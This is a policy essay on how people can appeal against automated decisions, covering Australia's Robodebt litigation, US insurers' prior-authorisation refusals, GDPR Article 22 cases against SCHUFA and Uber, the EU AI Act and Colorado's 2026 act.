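In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to declare her debt unlawful. After her lawyers filed their evidence, the department found that it had counted some of her income twice, cut the debt to about $700, and then reduced it to zero. According to *Justice for Robodebt*, by the royal commission's senior counsel Greggery (2023), the department's lawyers could then argue that the court had nothing useful left to decide. Cancelling her debt left the department free to keep averaging other people's incomes.

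Deanna Amato sued that June. The department had claimed $2,754 from her, sent the letters to an old address, and taken her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). Greggery writes that officials could not recalculate her debt to zero on the facts of her case. The department now had to defend its use of averaging, and it asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The opinion arrived on 24 September and confirmed that the scheme was unlawful.

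Even then the department took more than a month to tell its minister. On 19 November the minister announced that averaging alone would no longer be enough to raise a debt. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court made orders in Amato's favour that concerned only her debt. The scheme ended because a judge was about to rule on a method the government could no longer defend, and a defeat in the Federal Court would have been public and hard to confine to one person.

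On the day of the minister's announcement, the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, then settled the case for a further $112 million. When Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he also declared that debts based only on averaging were invalid for the whole group. At the time, he saw little evidence that senior officials had known they were breaking the law.

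The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the group sought to appeal against the first settlement, arguing that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. In June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set that settlement aside and approved a new one worth up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is for compensation. People whose money the government took on a debt based wholly on averaging can accept $1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. People who became mentally ill after someone close to them died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death. The last payments are due in July 2028.

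The first settlement paid about 394,000 people, who did not have to register. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who failed to register for the second would get nothing, and about 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. The groups eligible for each are not identical, but having to apply probably kept many people away, as it had with the original appeals. The affair has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), although the budget package that launched it was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

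### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials track tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and tell senior staff about them. It also asked for a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, publication of algorithms so that outside experts could examine them, and a body with power to audit automated systems.

Parliament reformed the tribunal first. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy. Its president is also responsible for telling ministers about systemic problems that appear in its cases. The same reform revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that used to monitor the tribunal system. Crikey reported that an earlier government had sidelined the council.

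Rules on automation have come more slowly. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a legal framework for automated government decisions in late 2024 and early 2025. The independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for such a framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), in March 2026, when the anti-corruption commission reported on six people Holmes had referred to it. An amendment to the Privacy Act that takes effect on 10 December 2026 will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. This may help people discover that software was involved, but the amendment gives them no way to appeal against the choice to use it.

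### The arithmetic of a successful appeal system

Robodebt involved concealment, but appeals can leave most errors uncorrected even when the deployer is honest. In a hypothetical example, an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year, and 10,000 of them are wrong. If 5 per cent of the people wronged appeal, the tribunal hears 500 cases. If 80 per cent of those succeed, the tribunal corrects 400 errors and 9,600 remain.

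The share of errors that appeals correct is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate:

$$0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.04$$

Better hearings do little for people who never appeal. A perfect tribunal would correct only another 100 errors, while doubling the appeal rate would correct another 400.

The agency's managers may see 400 reversals among 100,000 decisions in the same year, which looks like an error rate of 0.4 per cent. They also have little financial reason to investigate further. If each wrong decision saves the agency $1,000, it pays back $400,000 and keeps $9.6 million.

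### American health insurance

A much larger set of real figures comes from Medicare Advantage, the plans that private insurers run with public money for older and disabled Americans. These plans often require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted about 53 million such decisions in 2024. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. Appeals therefore led to about 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million refusals were never appealed.

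The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved. The best-known dispute about software concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off payment for care too early. They also allege that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals are reversed, that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, and that the company counts on so few people appealing. If both figures were right, appeals would undo about 18 of every 10,000 refusals.

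UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it only helps staff and families plan care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead. He also excused the families from first finishing Medicare's lengthy appeal process. The court has not found that the allegations are true.

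The families' lawyers' own figures don't support their claim that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, a persistent doctor, or a relative with time to make phone calls. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of refusals chosen at random from one week in June 2019. Of the refused prior authorisation requests, 13 per cent had met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers also reverse some refusals because a doctor sends in a missing document, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong given the documents the insurer had.

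If the 3.6 million unappealed refusals of 2024 were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 2.9 million of them would have been wrong. At the inspector general's rate, about 470,000 would have been wrong, which is still more than the number of refusals that appeals reversed.

### Making one ruling count for other people

The easiest fix is to publish the rulings. Lawyers for later claimants could then cite them, and journalists could count them. Publishing them would have removed the Australian government's main protection in 2017, when the public was already angry about the debts. But each person would still have to find the ruling and bring a case.

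Under a stronger rule, when a tribunal finds the method behind a decision unlawful, the deployer would have to appeal within a fixed time or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. In the 1980s, the US Social Security Administration followed certain appeal court rulings only for the person who had won. After a long fight over this practice, it went some way towards the stronger rule. Under regulations from 1990, it publishes a notice when such a ruling conflicts with its policy and applies the ruling to other claimants in that court's region.

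A deployer that loses before a tribunal can appeal to a higher court, so a single tribunal member, perhaps after a short hearing, need not decide policy for a whole country. Australian tribunal members disagreed about averaging, which was a good reason to get a higher court's answer. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government noted that most of Robodebt's targets were drawn in after early 2017. An appeal against Carney's first ruling might have spared a large share of them.

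The objection about unrepresentative appellants doesn't defeat this repair either, at least where the fault is legal. Carney's reasoning applied to anyone whose debt rested on averaging alone, however unusual the people whose appeals he heard. The repair works less well when the method is lawful but often gives wrong answers, because then someone has to find out how often.

Regulators could review a whole system when its *reversal rate*, the share of appeals that succeed, is high. Since 2026, US federal rules have required insurers to publish some of the data this would need, by reporting how many prior authorisation requests their Medicare Advantage plans approve after an appeal. The rules do not require an investigation when the figure is high.

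A fixed threshold would be a crude test, because the reversal rate depends partly on who appeals. In the invented example, 500 wronged people appeal and 400 win. If 100 people whom the agency had rightly refused also appeal and lose, the reversal rate is 400 out of 600, or 67 per cent. If 2,000 of them appeal and lose, it is 16 per cent. The agency is wrong equally often in both cases, but only the first would exceed a threshold of 25 per cent. A deployer could also keep the rate down by withdrawing decisions before a hearing, as the department did with Masterton, so a regulator would have to count those withdrawals as reversals. And a system that frightens people out of appealing might never produce enough cases for the threshold to be useful.

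For these reasons, a high reversal rate is better used to start an inquiry than to prove a fault, and a low rate doesn't show that the system is accurate. A random audit like the inspector general's can show how often decisions are wrong. If the agency in the example had independent reviewers recheck 400 randomly chosen decisions, they would expect to find about 40 errors and could estimate the true error rate to within about three percentage points. Auditors could do this every year without waiting for appeals.

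## What can a person contest under Article 22 of the GDPR?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits when an organisation may let software make decisions. Tribunals and auditors, by contrast, look for errors after an automated system has made its decisions. Article 22 has applied since May 2018 to companies as well as public bodies, so it covers many deployers whose choices a court can't examine through judicial review.

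The idea behind Article 22 dates back to at least 1978, when a French law barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An EU directive of 1995 turned this into a general right not to be subject to automated decisions, and the GDPR later replaced that directive.

### When software decides alone

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping Ines's housing benefit has a legal effect because it changes what the city owes her. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Most targeted advertising does not affect people significantly enough to qualify.

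People disagree about whether Article 22 covers temporary account blocks. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that a temporary block on an Uber driver's account fell outside the article because it had no lasting effect. Five years later the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber partly for temporary blocks, because drivers lost their income from the app while the blocks lasted.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a deployer can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require the human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token review. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

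Suppose one in four of the city's fraud flags is wrong, and a benefits officer confirms 99 of every 100. An officer who checked the files properly should have rejected about 25. The confirmation rate alone proves little, because an officer would rightly confirm nearly every flag from a very accurate system. Ines's lawyer therefore also needs the error rate, or evidence of how long the officer spends on each file.

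### The exceptions and the right to contest

Article 22(2) allows fully automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under Article 22(3), a deployer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) allows the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

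Ines's city would probably rely on a law that authorises automated checks, and Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions made under this second exception. The law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them. If they were too weak, she would have to challenge the law itself, as the claimants in the Dutch SyRI case did on human rights grounds.

Even where Article 22(3) applies, it sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a reviewer from outside the organisation. As with other individual appeals, a loan applicant who won would have no say over whether the bank keeps using its scoring model.

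The safeguards are also written for cases where the deployer was allowed to automate the decision. If no exception applies, a person can object that her case should not have been decided by software alone, even if the result was right. This objection is much closer to an appeal against deployment, because it holds for everyone whose case was decided in the same way.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

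SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a woman a poor credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

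If SCHUFA was right, the woman had no way to get her score explained. The lender that made the decision couldn't explain it, and SCHUFA could but didn't have to, because it hadn't made a decision. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in the protection.

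The ruling brought credit bureaus within Article 22, as Rijo notes, so they need one of the three exceptions and must explain their scoring to the people they score. The Court of Justice discussed those explanations further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025. The same reasoning could help people harmed by other systems. If a vendor scores Ines's claim and the city's officers almost always follow the score, she can argue that the vendor made the decision even though an officer signed it.

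However, the Court gave no percentage for how much a score must count before an organisation draws strongly on it. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly draws strongly on it, but a bank that also weighs income, savings and past repayments may not. The applicant usually can't see how much each factor counted.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to app-based work in April 2023. Drivers, most of them from Britain, had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola with support from a drivers' union. Uber had accused some of them of fraud and closed their accounts. In response to the suit, Uber said that specialists in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 the district court accepted that this review took the decisions outside Article 22.

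The appeal judges disagreed, holding that Uber hadn't shown its staff's involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. This sensibly put the burden of proof on Uber, which can produce records of who reviewed the case and what they considered, whereas a driver can't know what happened in an office in Kraków.

The judges ordered Uber to explain the deactivations and to give drivers information about how its software assigned work and set fares. Ola had to explain its use of "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles. Both companies had argued that such explanations would expose trade secrets or help people cheat, but the judges thought the effect on drivers mattered more.

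These rulings entitled the drivers to information they could use in a later dispute over their accounts or pay, but the judges did not order the companies to stop using the software. Some drivers still struggled to get the information. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not properly complied in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### The fine of €825 million

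The largest penalty under Article 22 so far began when 171 drivers in France, whose accounts Uber had deactivated, went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It complained to the French data protection authority on their behalf. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. No human reviewed these decisions first. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated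 decision-making* that the AP also found Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. The law caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the AP could have imposed up to €1.78 billion. It imposed 46 per cent of that.

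Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*).

The AP says Uber has stopped the violations, which should also benefit drivers who never complained. The drivers' complaint helped bring about this change, which individual appeals rarely achieve. The fine's contribution is less clear, because the violations ended in 2022, four years before the AP announced the fine. The investigation, bad publicity and the Amsterdam lawsuits may all have played a part.

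The 171 drivers gained much less. The EDPB lists a fine as the only sanction, and that money goes to the Dutch state. Uber was not ordered to restore accounts or repay lost earnings. A driver can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR but must show that the violation caused the harm. A driver whom Uber wrongly deactivated in 2018 waited eight years for the finding, and Uber could still get it overturned.

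The same group's complaints had already led to fines of €10 million over drivers' privacy rights and €290 million over transfers of their data to the United States. Together the three fines exceed €1.1 billion. The AP has not published how many drivers the software deactivated, so outsiders can't tell how many people might be owed compensation.

### When a regulator can ban the processing

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that each person has to invoke. If it were only a right, Uber could have automated every deactivation and added a human reviewer only when a driver objected. Under a prohibition, that practice is unlawful from the first decision, even if nobody complains.

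In their guidelines, the authorities interpret Article 22 as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice did the same in the SCHUFA case. The AP could therefore fine Uber for how it ran the system without deciding whether each driver had committed fraud.

Besides fining a deployer, regulators can use Article 58 of the GDPR to order it to bring its processing into line with the law, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Software can't score people without processing data about them, so a ban on processing that data is in effect an order to switch the software off. Regulators can use these powers for any breach of the GDPR, not only breaches of Article 22.

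Italy's data protection authority has used its power to restrict data processing several times. In March 2023 it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access to the chatbot there and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. An ordinary lawsuit would rarely suspend a service that quickly.

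The Italian authority's 2024 case against Foodinho, the food delivery company that runs Glovo in Italy, was more like Uber's. The authority opened an investigation after news reports that Foodinho had deactivated the account of a rider who had died in a road accident while making a delivery. It fined Foodinho €5 million, banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identities, and ordered changes to other practices, but let it keep running the rest of the system that managed the riders.

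Anyone whose data a deployer has misused can complain to a regulator free of charge, and certain organisations can complain on their behalf under Article 80. But a complainant can't insist on a ban, because the Court of Justice held in 2024 that a regulator that finds a breach need not impose a fine or another corrective measure if it isn't necessary. A complainant who disagrees with the regulator's decision can go to court. In related cases decided the same day as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that judges must fully review the decision, although the regulator keeps some discretion over the remedy.

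A complaint to the regulator may be the nearest thing in the GDPR to an appeal against deployment for people harmed by a private company's system. The regulator has to consider the complaint and has the power to stop the system, and a court can review its decision. But a busy regulator may take years or settle for a milder measure.

### Harm that Article 22 doesn't cover

A deployer can comply with Article 22 by adding a competent reviewer and keeping the same software. If the city hires enough officers to examine every fraud flag before stopping a payment, Ines is less likely to lose her benefit by mistake. But the software can go on flagging honest people, who then have to find payslips and answer questions. They can no longer rely on Article 22, even if most of the flags are wrong, though they might still use the GDPR's requirements for accurate data and fair processing.

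Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means. This limit is reasonable for a rule about automated decisions, but it makes the article a poor test of whether a system should be in use. An inaccurate system may comply with the article if a person genuinely supervises its decisions, and without that supervision even an accurate system may be unlawful.

The article also applies only to decisions about a person. If the city used software to choose neighbourhoods for extra inspections, Ines might get more visits because of her address, but the choice of neighbourhood would not obviously be a decision about her. If the software used only statistics on whole areas, it might involve no personal data. The article also would not help someone whose house burned for longer because one of San Francisco's driverless taxis had blocked a fire engine, since no company had used software to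 decide anything about that person.

### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Article 22 by replacing it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically even if none of the old exceptions applies, provided they have a lawful basis for using the data and put safeguards in place. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data.

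Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data. Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, so the government can change the scope of these rights without a new act.

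Since the change, a rejected job applicant in Britain can seldom object merely because the employer let software decide alone, which is the objection that works best against a deployment. She can still challenge her own rejection by arguing that the decision was wrong.

The British text is better for someone in Ines's position in one respect, because its safeguards also cover automated decisions that a law authorises. In the EU, her right to contest such a decision would depend on what the authorising law provides. The British regulator can still order an organisation to stop processing data unlawfully. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to check when staff came to work.

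### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposal replaced the right at the start of Article 22 with a statement that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of three conditions applied, as the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this changes Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a provision on when organisations may make them.

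The three conditions were the same as the old exceptions, so the new opening would not by itself have allowed many more decisions. But judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and deployers could have argued that a list of permitted uses should be read more broadly.

The more practical change concerned contracts. A bank that wants to automate loan decisions currently has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, and a customer can object that an employee could have decided instead. The Commission's text would remove that objection, because automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the decision. Supporters can point out that the present test is uncertain, since according to the authorities' guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical alternative to automated sifting.

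Customers would still have the right to contest the result, but a review after the decision is a weaker protection than a check before it. Suppose a delivery company's software would wrongly deactivate 100 couriers a year. If staff check each case first and catch half the errors, 50 couriers never lose work. If the software decides alone, and 20 couriers appeal and 16 win, the other 84 remain locked out. The 16 who win lose income while they wait.

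Member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. In its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note from the country chairing the talks, explained that the next version kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the form of a right. That version still eased the contract exception.

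The May version, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the form of Article 22, beginning with a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision. It also keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. But under its explanatory text, a deployer relying on a contract need not show that only software could have made the decision. The member states thus accepted much of the Commission's most useful change for businesses.

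Another amendment could affect people gathering evidence for an appeal. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request for personal data if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber had made a similar objection to the drivers' requests in Amsterdam, and the judges rejected it. The Council of the EU would instead require the organisation to show that the person intended to abuse the right, but one of its examples of abuse is a request meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A deployer could try to use that against Ines if she asked for her file so that she could sue.

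The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

In June, two parliamentary committees published a joint draft that largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed many amendments, including more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy that the campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking*.

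EU leaders had wanted the package agreed by the end of 2026, but in October observers expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the talks within Parliament had paused because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was divided. The existing Article 22 continues to apply until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

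## What appeal rights do the newer AI laws add?

Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies to Ines's case once an officer genuinely reviews every fraud flag, but the newer AI laws still can. In the EU, they let her ask how the software contributed to her result and complain to a regulator about the software itself. Colorado's law offers people a human review of their own case. None of these laws lets her appeal against the city's decision to use the software, though a European regulator could order the city to stop using it.

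The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works much like a product safety law. It puts more duties on developers than on deployers. An annex lists uses that count as *high-risk*, such as sorting job applicants, scoring people for credit and deciding who keeps a public benefit. The software Ines's city uses is high-risk by that definition.

### An explanation of one decision

*Article 86*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, lets a person ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

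Article 86 applies even if the software didn't make the decision alone, so the city can't refuse the request because an officer signed the letter. A proper answer would tell Ines that the software had matched her to someone else's earnings, which she needs to know to win her payment back. But the article sets no deadline for the answer and doesn't oblige the city to reconsider. It also doesn't entitle her to the software's error rate or test results, which she would need to challenge its use on everyone.

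AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that the right in Article 86 may change little in practice, because it overlaps with the GDPR's right to an explanation and covers only high-risk systems. That seems correct for decisions that software makes alone. Where an official makes the final decision, the GDPR offers much less, and Article 86 could matter more. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision, but the wording of Article 86 doesn't guarantee that.

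### Notice, impact assessments and the new dates

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, because people who don't know about the software won't ask for an explanation.

Article 27 bears more directly on the decision to deploy. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services and some lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The city would have to describe how it will use the software, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how staff will oversee it and what the city will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It would then have to send the results to the regulator and, as a public authority, enter a summary in an EU database.

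The city doesn't have to conclude that the software is worth using, and Ines has no right to appeal against the assessment. She could complain if the city never did one. A lawyer could challenge a careless assessment in a national court, as Ed Bridges's lawyers did with the Welsh police's data protection assessment.

Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their regulators, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. The amendment was the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, and it moved much faster than the changes to the GDPR. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), the Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

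The right to an explanation is in a different chapter and still takes effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A deployer can therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation until December 2027.

The deadlines are even later for older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, the Act applies to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If Ines's city bought its software in 2025 and nobody redesigns it, the city may not have to notify her for almost four more years.

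A private employer might never have this duty, because whether the rules apply depends on when the first unit of a given model went on the market, according to the preamble to the European Union's amendment. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 and remain outside the rules because another customer bought the identical tool in mid-2027. This spares developers from recertifying unchanged products, but it also exempts systems that nobody had to assess in the first place.

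### Why a complaint is weaker than an appeal

The Act's *market surveillance authorities* are national regulators that check whether AI systems comply with it. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to one. This right is open to more people than most appeal rights are. Ines, a claimants' association and a neighbour who has never claimed a benefit can all complain.

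Complainants are guaranteed little. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority takes complaints into account in its surveillance work and handles them under its own procedures. The article doesn't require it to investigate any particular complaint, decide it by a certain date or give reasons. An authority could therefore file Ines's complaint with others and do nothing more, whereas a tribunal would have to rule on her appeal.

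Her complaint must also allege a breach of the Act. Until the high-risk duties take effect, that breach would mostly have to be a banned practice, such as certain kinds of social scoring, or a failure to disclose AI-generated content. A complaint that the fraud software makes too many mistakes would probably fail today.

Under the GDPR, a data protection regulator must inform complainants within three months of the progress or outcome of their complaint, and they can go to court if it doesn't. The AI Act has no equivalent, although national law may let someone challenge an authority's inaction.

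The European Commission's AI Office handles some complaints itself. It supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, complainants must identify themselves and will receive a reference number. The AI Office will tell them if their complaint is outside its remit, and may refer it elsewhere with their consent.

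The 2026 amendment gives national authorities and companies under investigation rights that the person who complained does not have. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. The company under investigation receives the preliminary findings, can see the file, and can offer commitments that end the case. The AI Office must, however, publish its final decision.

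### Can an authority order a system withdrawn?

If a national authority has good reason to think that a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority can require the developer or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall it. The difference between withdrawal and recall is important for Ines, because withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can put the software out of service in organisations that already have it.

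Article 82 goes further by letting a market surveillance authority require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. This is unusually close to merits review of a deployment. The authority would have to consider how well the system works, which the judges in the London facial recognition case refused to do.

The AI Office can also withdraw and recall the systems it supervises, and the European Union expressly allows it to use its powers after a complaint. A complaint can therefore lead to the outcome Ines's neighbours want, but nobody can make the authority pursue it. Most of the duties for high-risk systems haven't started, so there is no record yet of how willing authorities are to take a benefits system or hiring tool out of use.

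Consumer organisations have a firmer legal route against companies. Since 27 July 2026, they have been able to enforce the Act through representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of a group of affected people and can ask a court to stop the breach. These actions apply to traders' dealings with consumers, so they couldn't normally be used against a city's welfare office.

### Colorado's right to a second look

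Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) focuses on individual decisions. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and public benefits when software *materially influences* them, meaning that the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

Suppose a landlord in Denver rejects Maya, a prospective tenant, because a screening tool gave her a low score. The landlord had to tell her beforehand that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how she can exercise her rights. If she asks, it must tell her how to correct false personal data, such as an eviction that belongs to someone else. She can't demand that the landlord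 correct the score itself, because the act's right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores.

Maya can also ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. Under the act, the reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the software's output. They must consider the available evidence and may not default to what the software recommended.

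The landlord owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so deployers may argue that reviews are too expensive. If an employer rejected 40,000 applicants a year with a screening tool, 5 per cent of them asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the employer would need 1,000 hours of staff time, or about half of one full-time job. A large company would struggle to call that unreasonable, but it would have a better argument if most of the 40,000 asked.

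Delay is a bigger problem for Maya. The draft rules use California's time limits of ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 to respond, according to AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a letter from a lenders' association. Suppose the landlord rejects her on 1 March and explains why on 31 March, and she makes a request that day. If the landlord takes the full 45 days, she hears back on 15 May, and the act does not require the landlord to hold the flat for her until then.

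The act protects some people harmed by software much less. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so someone in Ines's position in the United States might have no rights under it. The act also exempts health insurers and health-care providers from most of its requirements, except when they act as employers. A patient whose insurer used a tool like nH Predict to cut off care would have to rely on other laws.

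If the landlord ignores Maya, she can't sue under the act, because only the state attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the landlord 60 days to fix the violation before taking action, unless it was knowing or repeated. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act takes effect halfway through that year, but this is still a small staff to oversee every landlord, lender and employer in Colorado.

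### What Colorado repealed

Colorado's 2026 act replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. The 2024 act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. The 2026 act drops that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

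Suppose Maya's landlord uses a tool that unfairly rejects Black applicants. Under the 2024 act, the attorney general could have contested the deployment on everyone's behalf by arguing that the landlord was careless to use the tool at all. Under the 2026 act, a landlord that sends clear notices and reviews cases on request has complied, however bad the tool is. Maya herself would have had no more right to contest the deployment under the 2024 act, because both acts leave enforcement to the attorney general.

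People can still sue for discrimination under older Colorado law. The 2026 act helps them a little by confirming that both developers and deployers can be liable, and by voiding most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. The disclosures it requires may also give claimants evidence they couldn't get before.

### The dispute over the draft rules

How useful the Colorado rights are will depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August. It would require deployers to give specific reasons. A landlord couldn't just cite its internal policies. If it relied on a score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

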